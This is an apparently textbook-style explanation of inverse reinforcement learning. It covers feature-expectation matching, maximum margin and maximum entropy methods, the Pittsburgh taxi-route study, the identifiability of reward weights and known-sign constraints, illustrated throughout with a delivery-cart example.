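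Straight-line distance is a stricter measure than necessary. Since the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the error in value cannot exceed the largest error in any single feature total. If an algorithm minimises that largest error, as a game-theoretic one from 2008 does, an accuracy of ε/2 per feature is enough, and the factor k in front of the logarithm disappears. For 50 features, the same inequality then gives about 1,500 recordings instead of 76,000.

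Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer recordings than the bound requires. In their grid world of 128 by 128 cells, each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction, and γ was 0.99. With the full list of 64 features, one for every block, the bound requires about 100,000 recordings to come within a tenth of the largest possible total. In practice, a few recordings were enough to bring the learner close to the demonstrator's performance.

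Abbeel and Ng compared fitting reward weights with three ways of copying actions directly. One repeated whatever the demonstrator had done in a cell and moved at random in cells missing from the recordings, and it needed far more recordings. The other two used a single rule for each block of cells, either the demonstrator's most common action there or a random choice in the demonstrator's proportions. Neither reached the demonstrator's performance, because the best path often requires different moves within one block. The same blocks worked well as reward features because the planner could still choose a separate action for every cell.

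The grid favoured the method because most of the true weights were zero. Errors in most feature totals therefore did not affect a policy's true reward, whereas the bound has to hold for the worst possible weights. The scoring also favoured the method, because Abbeel and Ng scored the best policy in the returned collection, which cannot be identified without the true reward.

### Five driving styles

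Abbeel and Ng used a highway simulator to test the method on a human demonstrator. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, so the driver sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds per style with the fifteen indicators for lane and distance, then picked a policy by inspection.

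| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Time in right lane, demonstrator | Time in right lane, learner | Weight on collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.8% | 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | −0.106 |
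| Right lane nasty: drive off-road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.009 |

The collision weight has the right sign in the four styles where the driver cared about collisions. In the fifth, the driver was indifferent to them, and the weight is close to zero, compared with 0.81 for the middle lane. The learner still crashes about as often as the demonstrator did, because staying in the middle lane at that speed causes crashes.

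Other weights are harder to defend. In the middle-lane style, the right lane has a weight of −0.51 and the left lane −0.28, although the driver had no reason to prefer the left lane to the right. Abbeel and Ng describe the weights as generally making intuitive sense, but their theory gives no guarantees about the weights. The learner's behaviour did not always match the demonstrator's closely either. The nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%. Nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, so the experiment could not measure how much value was lost through such differences.

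### Maximum margin planning

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works within one environment, whereas an outdoor robot has a new map on every trip. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) fit a single weight vector to demonstrations from many maps, each with its own start and goal. The weights must make each demonstrated route score better than every alternative on the same map, by a margin that grows with the difference between the two routes. The designer supplies a loss function to measure that difference, such as the number of cells on the alternative route that the demonstrator did not visit. The method chooses the weight vector with the smallest norm that satisfies these constraints. If none does, it allows violations but penalizes them.

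The designer also chooses the loss function by hand, and this choice affects the weights. If the cart's designer gives A and C a loss of 1 each, the smallest costs that satisfy both margins are 0.625 for a minute and 0.75 for ten metres of grass. If C gets a loss of 2 because it shares less road with B, the costs become 0.875 and 1.25, so ten metres of grass counts as much as 1.43 minutes instead of 1.2.

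To find the weights, the learner plans a route on each map after adding the loss to the reward, which makes departures from the demonstration artificially attractive. It then shifts the weights towards the demonstrated route's feature totals and away from the planned route's. Any fast route planner can do the planning, so the method scales to large maps. In one test, Ratliff and colleagues derived features from the colours of a satellite image and trained the learner on a single example path. After an example that followed a road, the learner planned along roads in a different part of the image, and after one that kept to the trees, it planned through trees.

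Ratliff and colleagues consider matching feature expectations an unnecessarily strong goal, since it makes the learner nearly as good as the demonstrator for every reward in the span. They want only to reproduce the routes, and take no position on whether the demonstrator has a reward function. Their approach is weakest when the demonstrator is inconsistent. They look for weights that make the recorded route clearly the best, and no such weights exist for a person who takes route B on most mornings and route C on some.

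### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle inconsistent demonstrators by predicting a probability for every route. They keep Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner's average feature totals equal the demonstrator's, but point out that more than one pattern of behaviour can satisfy it. Suppose the cart's route C is closed and a new route D takes 8 minutes and crosses 10 metres of grass. The demonstrator's trips average 7 minutes and 15 metres of grass. Someone could produce these averages by alternating between B and D, or by taking A on a quarter of trips and B on the rest.

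The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, selects one distribution from all those that match the averages. The entropy of a distribution P over routes is −Σ P ln P, which is highest when the probabilities are equal and zero when one route is certain. Choosing the matching distribution with the highest entropy avoids any preference among routes that the averages do not require. In the example, alternating between B and D has an entropy of 0.69, and the mixture of A and B has 0.56. The highest entropy of any matching distribution is 0.90, with A on 11.6% of trips, B on 61.6% and D on 26.8%.

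The exponential formula of the noisily rational model follows from this principle. Write f(ζ) for the feature totals of a route ζ and f̃ for the demonstrator's average totals. The task is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) while Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and the probabilities sum to 1. Introduce a multiplier for each constraint, w for the feature totals and λ for the sum, and set the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero:

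−ln P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + λ = 0,

so P(ζ) ∝ exp(w·f(ζ)).

The reward weights are thus the multipliers that enforce the match, with the confidence parameter β absorbed into them.

Maximizing entropy gives a single distribution over routes, but sometimes more than one set of weights produces it. Going from route A to D, and from D to B, saves 2 minutes and adds ten metres of grass each time. Because these changes are the same, penalties of 0.83 per minute and 0.83 per ten metres of grass produce the same percentages above as penalties of 0.42 per minute and nothing for grass.

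To fit the weights, the learner maximises the probability of the recordings. The average log probability of a recording is w·f̃ − ln Z(w), where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(ζ)) over all available routes. Differentiating ln Z(w) gives the model's own expected totals, so

gradient = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

which is the observed feature totals minus the expected ones. If the model predicts more grass than the demonstrator crosses, the penalty on grass goes up. When the gradient reaches zero, the totals match, and the guarantee for imitation applies as before. In environments without randomness, this likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

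With routes A, B and C open again, the demonstrator makes 100 recorded trips, 9 by A, 67 by B and 24 by C. They average 5.88 minutes and 25.4 metres of grass. Zero weights predict equal thirds, which average 6.67 minutes and 23.3 metres. The gradient is the recorded average minus the predicted one, or −0.79 for minutes and +0.21 for tens of metres of grass. A first step of a tenth of the gradient penalises time but slightly rewards grass. The model now predicts 6.11 minutes and 27.9 metres. Both figures are too high, so the second step penalises both. The weights settle at −1.01 and −1.02, close to the true −1 and −1. Their ratio is so accurate because this method, unlike the margin methods, uses how often the demonstrator takes the worse routes.

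The method needs some inconsistency in the recorded trips. If all 100 trips use B, scaling up any costs that favour B always makes the recordings more probable, so the weights grow without limit. A penalty on large weights prevents this. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result that such a penalty is equivalent to requiring the feature averages to match only approximately, with more leeway for averages that are less certain.

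A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected feature totals in two passes over the road map. The backward pass starts at the destination and assigns each road segment a number, the sum of exp(reward) over all ways of finishing the trip from there. The probability of each turn is proportional to the next segment's number multiplied by exp(reward) for getting there. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each segment. Multiplying the visits by the segments' features and summing gives the expected totals.

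Random environments can skew the predictions of Ziebart and colleagues' method. It multiplies each path's exponential weight by the chance that the environment allows that path, on the assumption that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose one action earns 2 for certain and another earns 0 or 4 with equal chance. The average of exp(0) and exp(4) is 27.8, while exp(2) is 7.4, so the formula predicts the gamble 79% of the time, although both actions earn 2 on average. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, counts the treatment of random transitions among the method's main theoretical drawbacks. Ziebart's later variant, maximum causal entropy, lets each choice depend only on what the agent knows at the time, so it gives the two actions equal probability.

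The original version is still used. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same likelihood and gradient, and Villin and colleagues minimise a closely related loss.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how drivers choose routes. They used GPS devices to record over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks. After matching the traces to a road map and splitting them into about 13,000 trips, they discarded some 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. The map had more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions. Ziebart and colleagues believed their project was the largest application of inverse reinforcement learning at the time, though the work at Google Maps has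 since been far larger.

The hand-made list had 22 features. Most measured how many miles of a route were on each type of road, in each speed category and on roads with each number of lanes. The rest counted turns of each kind, from straight on to hard right. Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its origin and destination.

| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% correct | Average log probability of the actual route |
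|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Turn-by-turn model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Turn-by-turn model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Learning the weights was clearly better than assuming that drivers want the fastest route, while the choice of fitting method mattered less. Maximum entropy beat the best turn-by-turn prediction by about one percentage point of distance, a difference that Ziebart and colleagues report as statistically significant. Its lead in log probability means that it typically gave the driver's actual route nearly three times as much probability. To save computing time, Ziebart and colleagues fitted it over a fixed set of reasonably good paths. This may explain some of the lead, because a model that spreads its probability over fewer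 paths can give each one more.

The turn-by-turn model applies the exponential rule at every junction, using the cost of the best route after each turn. Ziebart and colleagues object that this makes predictions depend on where the roads branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first stretch. The turn-by-turn model splits its probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the way back, the roads branch differently, so the percentages change. Maximum entropy gives each route a third of the probability in both directions.

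Treating every path as a separate option has its own drawback, because near-duplicates count twice. If the cart's town paves a second route with the same minutes and grass as B, the model with the true costs gives the two routes a combined share of 80%, up from 67% for B alone, although the demonstrator has no new kind of route to choose. A model of real streets has many such near-duplicates.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same drivers, added traffic reports, time of day and day of the week to the list of features. Motorway miles in the rush hour, for example, became a separate feature with its own weight. The model, which knew the destination, predicted the next turn correctly at 91.0% of 55,725 junctions where the driver had a real choice, and at 93.2% with the added context. The best models that only counted past turns at each junction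 reached 86.2%. These counting models did worse when they used more of the trip's history or a more exact destination, because few past trips matched on every detail. A model that learns a weight for each kind of road can use a trip on one street to predict a choice on another.

For whole routes, the extended model predicted 82.6% of the distance correctly, up from 78.8% in the first paper. This gain cannot be attributed to the context features alone, because Ziebart and colleagues also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20% and added a separate feature for every road segment to capture whatever the list had missed. To keep the model from using these hundreds of thousands of extra weights to memorise the training routes, they penalised the square of every weight. A segment's own weight therefore moves far from zero only when many trips support it, and on streets with little data the model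 still relies mostly on the short list of shared features.

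## Measuring how much the weights remain undetermined

Every fitting method returns one weight vector, even when many others fit the recordings equally well. Given the same choice of route B, maximum margin planning equated ten metres of grass with 1.2 minutes under one loss function and 1.43 minutes under another. A designer needs the whole range of weights consistent with the recordings to judge how far to trust such a number. The simplest case assumes that some weighting of the listed features gives the true reward and that the demonstrator always acts optimally.

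### The feasible weight set

Each option that a demonstrator passes over rules out some weights. If the cart's demonstrator takes B when A is available, B can cost no more than A:

6c₁ + 2c₂ ≤ 10c₁, so c₂ ≤ 2c₁.

Passing over C gives a second condition:

6c₁ + 2c₂ ≤ 4c₁ + 5c₂, so c₂ ≥ 2c₁/3.

On a graph with c₁ on the horizontal axis and c₂ on the vertical, each condition restricts the weights to one side of a line through the origin. The feasible weight set is the wedge where the two regions overlap, which is 29.7 degrees wide and contains ratios c₂/c₁ between 0.67 and 2. The conditions also force both penalties to be at least zero, so in this example nobody has to state in advance that grass is bad.

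Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, which they credit to Ng and Russell. For every state s, every action a that the demonstrator's policy takes there and every alternative b,

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s, a) is the vector of feature expectations from taking a in s and following the demonstrator's policy afterwards. Each inequality keeps a half-space, and the feasible weight set is the intersection of them all. Zero always belongs to it. If it contains nothing else, the list may lack a feature.

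The derivation also assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities and which options were open to the demonstrator. If a rule forbade carts from crossing more than 30 metres of grass, C would not have been an option. Only the comparison with A would then constrain the weights, and the wedge would widen from 29.7 to 180 degrees.

Recordings supply inequalities only for the states they visit, so a few well-chosen ones can narrow down the weights more than many others. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six cells, coloured white or grey. The complete optimal policy implies that both colours carry a penalty and that grey is bad enough to justify a detour. One recording implies only that neither colour is rewarding and that grey is no better than white, but another that starts in the top right cell, where the detour begins, yields the same feasible set of weights as the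 complete policy.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) relax the assumption that demonstrators behave optimally in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. For each demonstrator, they set a limit ε on how much less reward that person's behaviour may earn than the best behaviour. They then keep every reward function under which all demonstrators stay within their limits. Because scaling the rewards would also scale these losses, they fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

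The same idea works for the cart's penalties. Scaled to sum to 1, the true penalties are 0.5 each, which gives routes A, B and C total penalties of 5, 4 and 4.5. If the learner knows only that the demonstrator who takes B loses at most 0.5 compared with the best route, the range for c₂/c₁ widens to between 0.43 and 3. Adding a second demonstrator who takes C, also with a limit of 0.5, shrinks the range to between 0.43 and 1, so even a demonstrator who chooses badly can be informative. But each limit must be at least as large as the demonstrator's actual loss. If the learner treats the second demonstrator as optimal, the range becomes 0.43 to 0.67, which excludes the true ratio of 1.

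### Features that do not vary, or vary together

Suppose the designer adds doors to the cart's list, and every route passes through two of them. The differences from route B are then:

| Route | Minutes | Grass (tens of metres) | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −2 | 0 |
| C | −2 | +3 | 0 |

Every route passes through two doors, so a penalty of c₃ per door adds 2c₃ to every route and never changes which one is best. The demonstrations can't determine the weight, even if the demonstrator chooses noisily, because the extra term also cancels from the choice probabilities. Fitting software will still report a number. In maximum entropy fitting, the gradient for the door weight is the observed number of doors minus the expected number, 2 − 2 = 0, so the weight stays at the initial value the designer chose. If that value was zero, the output looks like evidence that the demonstrator doesn't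 mind doors.

Features that move together, such as distance and time on grass, cause the same trouble in a less obvious form. Three features can also overlap when no two of them do. If ten metres of grass always take half a minute, then total minutes, minutes on pavement and distance across grass are such a trio, since

total minutes = minutes on pavement + 0.5 × tens of metres of grass.

No two of these are proportional, so a designer who checks correlations pair by pair can miss the problem. The rank of the table of differences reveals it. The rank is the largest number of columns one can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others, and for this trio it is at most 2.

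Rank also limits how many feature weights can be determined. Three routes give only two independent differences, so one choice among them can never determine three weights. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for a player with a linear reward, which cannot be recovered exactly if the number of actions minus one is smaller than the number of features. A fourth route would raise the cart's limit to three, but the weight on doors would remain undetermined unless the new route had a different number of doors from the others.

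Chance can make the weights of two features impossible to separate, even when the features look different in every recording. Suppose a route has a gate that is open on half of all arrivals, and the feature list contains both "found the gate open" and "found the gate shut". The demonstrator chooses a route before seeing the gate, so only the average of the two weights affects the choice. Skalse and Abate (2023) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by positive rescaling, shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that preserve its average. The gate example is a shift of this last kind. A rank check should therefore use each option's expected feature totals, because the recorded totals would make the two gate features look separable.

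### Shaping inside the feature span

Some features vary at every step of every recording, yet their weights cannot be learned. One example is "metres gained towards the door", which is positive when the cart approaches its destination and negative when it retreats. Without discounting, its total over any completed trip is the distance from depot to door, whichever route the cart takes. The feature is a shaping term whose potential is minus the remaining distance, so its weight is as undetermined as the weight on doors.

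The general argument starts from the noisily rational model applied to each action separately. Write V(s) for the value of being in state s under this model. The probability of an action is

π(a|s) = exp(β[R(s, a) + γE V(s′) − V(s)]),

where s′ is the next state. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE V(s′).

Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state: each choice gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. Now take two rewards, R and R′, that produce the same policy. Their logarithmic terms are equal, so subtraction leaves

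R′(s, a) − R(s, a) = D(s) − γE D(s′),

where D is the difference between the two value functions. The right-hand side is an expected shaping term with potential −D. According to Kang, the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity in their version of the model.

If both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, the left-hand side is (w′ − w)·φ(s, a), where the features may depend on the action as well as the state. Two weight vectors are therefore indistinguishable exactly when the difference between their rewards is a shaping term. The shaping terms and the span of the features are both linear spaces, and the remaining ambiguity is their intersection. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for tasks of fixed length.

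The result describes what remains undetermined even with unlimited data. It assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities, γ and β, that the demonstrator follows the exponential rule, and that the data reveal the demonstrator's policy in every reachable state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show that the ambiguity may no longer reduce to shaping if the demonstrator follows a different rule or obeys safety constraints.

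Shehab and colleagues tested how much features help in a 5 by 5 grid where the agent makes 15 moves. In the open grid, the policy identified the reward up to a constant even without features, because behaviour changes as the deadline approaches and a single fixed reward has to explain every step. With a wall along the left side, the policy no longer did so, since the rewards of the cells behind the wall could change without affecting it.

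They then restricted the reward in the walled grid to two features, the distances to a burger joint and a charging station. In three of the four placements they present, the only shaping term these features can express is zero, so the policy determines both weights. In the fourth, the features can also express constant rewards, so the policy determines the reward only up to an additive constant. This happens, for example, when the landmarks are in opposite corners, because the two distances then sum to 8 in every cell.

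### Rank conditions

A designer can test for overlap by building a matrix with one row for each pair of state and action. The first |S| columns contain I − γP(a), stacked for all actions, and their weighted sums are the shaping terms. The other k columns contain the features. For a noisily rational demonstrator in a task that never ends, the policy determines all k weights exactly when

rank = |S| + k.

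The amount by which the rank falls short equals the number of independent directions in which the weights can change without detection. If the features can express a constant reward, the rank is at most |S| + k − 1, and the reward is identifiable only up to a constant.

Full rank is not enough to determine the weights when the demonstrator is strictly optimal. The cart's table for minutes and grass has full rank, but the wedge of possible weights remains because a demonstrator who always takes B reveals only the signs of the differences in cost. A noisily rational demonstrator also reveals their sizes. The usual condition for learning a linear reward from noisy choices between pairs of trajectories is similar to full rank. The feature differences must span the whole k-dimensional space, as *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes.

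### More environments and more discount factors

A second environment helps because its shaping terms are different, so a change in the weights goes undetected only if it is a shaping term in both environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) expresses this as rank conditions for two noisily rational demonstrators who share a reward. The two environments must have the same states and actions but may differ in their transition probabilities and discount factors. An unrestricted reward can be identified up to a constant exactly when the matrix that joins the two sets of shaping columns has rank 2|S| − 1. With k linearly independent features, a larger matrix must have rank 2|S| + k, or 2|S| + k − 1 if the features can express a constant.

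In their investment example, a firm chooses how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level that fluctuates on its own. The model has 400 states, and the two environments differ in how strongly productivity fluctuates. Without features, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification. With three features (output, remaining capital and investment), the rank was 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the two policies determined all three weights exactly.

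The unrestricted reward could not be identified because productivity is exogenous, meaning that the agent's actions do not affect it. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can identify an unrestricted reward in such a setting. A bonus for high productivity raises the value of every policy equally, so demonstrations cannot reveal it. The three features removed the problem because no weighted sum of them can express such a bonus.

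Observing a demonstrator with a different discount factor can help determine the weights, as observing a second environment can. Suppose the cart's list contains "arrived at the gate", with weight a, and "left the gate", with weight b, and the cart always leaves one step after it arrives. Each passage through the gate contributes a + γb, discounted to the time of arrival, so one demonstrator reveals only that sum. If a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 reveals a sum of 2.3 and another with γ = 0.5 reveals 3.5, then b = −3 and a = 5.

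This calculation requires the right discount factors. If the learner wrongly assumes the second one is 0.7, it infers b = −6 and a = 7.7. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) warns that if the discount factors are wrong, the set of rewards that fit may exclude the true one, and recommends inferring the factors along with the reward.

For strictly optimal demonstrators, the layout of the environment also affects how much the weights remain undetermined. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two small grids with the same two features and the same true weights. The feasible set from the first grid lies strictly inside the one from the second, so a reward learned in the first works in both, but one learned in the second may fail in the first. The paper also proves that unlimited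 feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity whenever another environment has feature differences outside the span of those in the first.

Larian and colleagues generated 50 grids with a shared reward and held back 10 for testing. An algorithm chose grids and feedback to cover as many distinct inequalities as possible. The rewards learned this way led to no loss on the test grids, while the same amount of feedback spread at random led to clear losses. The algorithm knew the true reward when choosing, so the result shows what well-chosen environments can achieve but does not indicate how well a designer without that knowledge would do.

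### Checking a feature list in practice

A designer can run the rank check before recording any demonstrations, since it needs only the features and a model of the environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why this works for noisily rational demonstrators with linear rewards. They use the Hessian, a matrix that measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. The directions in which the Hessian shows no worsening are exactly those that the data cannot determine. These directions are the same for all weights, so a designer can compute them from any guess at the weights.

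Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Singular values help detect this because they measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and are zero where rank is missing. For two environments and an unrestricted reward, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value to exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix and |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.025.

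The next check is the width of the feasible set. An early method, which Brown and Niekum attribute to Cakmak and Lopes, estimates the set's volume by drawing random weight vectors from a box and counting how many satisfy every inequality. This volume can mislead. Suppose the cart's list also includes road crossings, with none on A, one on B and two on C, and the demonstrator takes A on some days and B on others. If both choices are optimal, A and B must tie, so 4c₁ = 2c₂ + c₃. Penalties of (1, 2, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 4) all fit, so the weights are still undetermined. But the weights that satisfy the equation lie on a flat sheet with zero volume, which wrongly suggests that no uncertainty remains.

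Angles and volumes also depend on units. For the same data, the cart's wedge is 29.7 degrees wide with grass in tens of metres, 7.5 degrees with grass in metres and 5.7 degrees with grass in hundreds of metres. Fixing one weight and finding the lowest and highest values that each of the others can take is more informative, and takes two linear programs for each of those other weights. For the cart, this shows that ten metres of grass count as much as somewhere between 0.67 and 2 minutes, whichever units are used.

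When the demonstrator is noisily rational, standard errors replace hard limits on the weights. For the cart at β = 1, the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the routes' feature totals. Dividing its inverse by the number of trips gives approximate squared errors, and after 100 trips the standard error is about 0.16 for each weight. The two errors tend to rise and fall together, so the ratio c₂/c₁ has a standard error of only 0.07. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error, weighted by the Hessian, shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recordings, so halving the error takes about four times as many recordings.

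The last check is whether the remaining feasible weights would lead to different choices at a new site. Consider a choice between a 9-minute paved route and a 5-minute route across 60 metres of lawn. The lawn route is better only if c₂/c₁ is below 0.67, which is the lower edge of the feasible range. Every feasible weight vector therefore ranks the paved route at least as high, and the designer can predict the choice without knowing the weights. This comparison is the earlier one between B and C with both feature differences doubled. In general, the designer can predict a new choice from the recordings when its feature differences are a sum of the observed ones, each multiplied by a non-negative number.

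At the site with an 11-minute paved route and a 5-minute route across 55 metres of lawn, the two routes are equally good at a ratio of 1.09, which is well inside the range. With c₁ fixed at 1, the lawn route could be anywhere from 2.3 minutes better to 5 minutes worse than the paved one. Trips by a noisily rational demonstrator narrow this down, but the true difference is only half a minute in favour of the lawn. After 100 trips, the estimate of this difference has a standard error of about 0.4 minutes, so the fitted weights would pick the wrong route about one time in ten. After 400 trips, that falls to about one time in 200. If the routes also had different numbers of doors, no number of trips at the original site would show which was better.

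## Fixing the direction of a feature in advance

Designers usually know whether more of a feature is good or bad. For a delivery cart, for example, longer trips and more wheel wear are both bad. A known-sign constraint gives the learner this knowledge before it sees any demonstrations. The constraint states that more of a feature is always good, or always bad, when the other features stay the same. It does not specify the size of the feature's weight.

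For the cart, the constraint requires both penalties, c₁ per minute and c₂ per ten metres of grass, to be at least zero. How much this narrows the range of possible weights depends on the data the learner already has.

| Choices observed | Possible directions of (c₁, c₂), signs unknown | Possible directions, signs known |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360° | 90° |
| B over A | 180° | 63.4° |
| B over C | 180° | 56.3° |
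| B over both A and C | 29.7° | 29.7° |

The choice of B over A shows only that c₂ ≤ 2c₁. Half of all directions satisfy this, including those of a demonstrator who enjoys driving on grass. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm chose one of these directions in its first round, when it rewarded the cart for driving on grass. If the signs of c₁ and c₂ are known, c₂/c₁ must lie between 0 and 2, which leaves a wedge of 63.4 degrees. Once the learner has also seen B preferred to C, the sign constraint adds nothing.

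Known signs therefore help most when there is little data. Each one halves the set of possible directions, so fifteen leave 1/32,768 of the original set. They also help with features whose weights can never be learned from the demonstrations, such as doors at the cart's original site, where every route has two. If the designer specifies that doors never make a route better, the learner can still predict that, of two routes with equal minutes and grass, the one with fewer doors is no worse.

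### Monotone rewards

If a reward is not a weighted sum, the designer can require it to be monotone instead of fixing the signs of its weights. Once every bad feature has been multiplied by −1, so that more is always better, a reward is monotone if a state that scores at least as high as another on every feature never gets a lower reward. A weighted sum is monotone exactly when none of its weights is negative, but many other rewards are monotone too. The demonstrator who minds grass only when it is wet has the reward −g × r, where g is the amount of grass and r is 1 in wet weather and 0 otherwise. This reward never rises when g or r rises, so a learner restricted to monotone rewards can represent it even if nobody lists the product as a feature.

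Some neural networks are monotone by construction. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) describes a design that Sill published in 1997. The network computes several groups of weighted sums with non-negative weights, takes the largest sum in each group, and outputs the smallest of these. Raising an input cannot lower any of the sums, so it cannot lower the output. One group of two sums is enough to represent the penalty for a cart whose wheels clog after 30 metres of grass. If g is the total distance over grass so far, in tens of metres, the penalty max(g, 5g − 12) rises by 1 for each of the first three ten-metre stretches and by 5 for each later one.

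Simply forbidding negative weights in an ordinary network is too restrictive. As *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains, the usual activation functions are convex, so such a network can only fit functions whose slope never falls. It could not represent someone who cares a lot about the first ten centimetres between a cup and a laptop but hardly at all about ten more once they are a metre apart. Runje and Shankaranarayana address this with special activation functions, and their method lets the designer constrain only the inputs whose direction is known.

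*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) expresses doubts about monotonic networks in general, on the grounds that their constraints either limit what the network can express or make it hard to train. Newer designs address the problem of limited expressiveness. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a network that can approximate any monotone function, but uses it to certify that a system is safe rather than to learn a reward.

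### A game against the worst weights

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used known signs to learn policies that can be better than the demonstrator's. They orient every feature so that more is better and scale it to lie between −1 and 1. The true weights are unknown, but they are non-negative and sum to 1. Syed and Schapire then set up a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner chooses a policy π, or a random mixture of policies, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst next to the demonstrator:

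game value = max over π of min over w of w·(μ(π) − μ_E).

Each entry of μ(π) − μ_E is the learner's lead over the demonstrator on one feature. A weighted average of these leads is never below the smallest one, so the opponent puts all the weight on the feature where the lead is smallest. The learner therefore tries to make its smallest lead as large as possible.

The game value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it would be the same if the opponent chose the weights first, and it can't be negative in that case because the best policy for any given weights earns at least as much as the demonstrator does.

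The value is positive when some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature. For example, a cart demonstrator who tosses a coin each morning to choose between routes A and C averages 7 minutes and 25 metres of grass per trip. Always taking B saves a minute and five metres, which is an improvement under any permitted weights. With grass measured in tens of metres, the smaller of these two improvements is 0.5. Taking A instead of B on one trip in twelve raises the smaller improvement to 0.67 by giving up a little time for less grass. Under the true penalties, this mixture has an average penalty of 8.17 per trip, compared with 9.5 for the demonstrator. A learner that matches feature expectations would have to reproduce the coin toss, because no other mixture of the three routes has the same averages.

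Knowing the sign of each feature's weight does not always let the learner outperform an inconsistent demonstrator. A demonstrator who tosses a coin to choose between routes B and C averages 5 minutes and 35 metres of grass, and no mixture of routes improves one figure without worsening the other. Always taking B would give a lower total penalty under the true weights, but it would be worse than the coin toss if the demonstrator cared only about time. The game value is zero, so the learner is guaranteed only to do as well as the demonstrator.

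### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

There are far too many policies to list, so Syed and Schapire solve the game with an algorithm that Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games. It runs for a fixed number of rounds T.

1. Estimate μ_E from the recordings and give each of the k features a weight of 1/k.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights and compute its feature expectations.
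3. Convert the policy's lead on each feature i into a score between 0 and 1: [(1 − γ)(μᵢ(π) − μ_E,ᵢ) + 2]/4.
4. Multiply each feature's weight by b raised to the power of its score, where b = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)). Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and return to step 2.
5. After T rounds, return a policy that draws one of the T policies at random at the start of each trip, with equal probabilities.

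Since b is less than 1, features on which the policy is ahead lose weight to those on which it lags. In the example where the demonstrator alternates between A and C, B is the best route when the weights are equal. B's lead is larger on time than on grass, so each round of B moves weight towards grass. Once grass has two thirds of the weight, A becomes the best route. One round of A moves the weights back as far as eleven rounds of B moved them, so A is chosen in about one round in twelve. This ratio gives the best mixture of the two routes.

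Syed and Schapire prove that, given enough rounds and recordings, with high probability

value of the learner ≥ value of the demonstrator + game value − ε.

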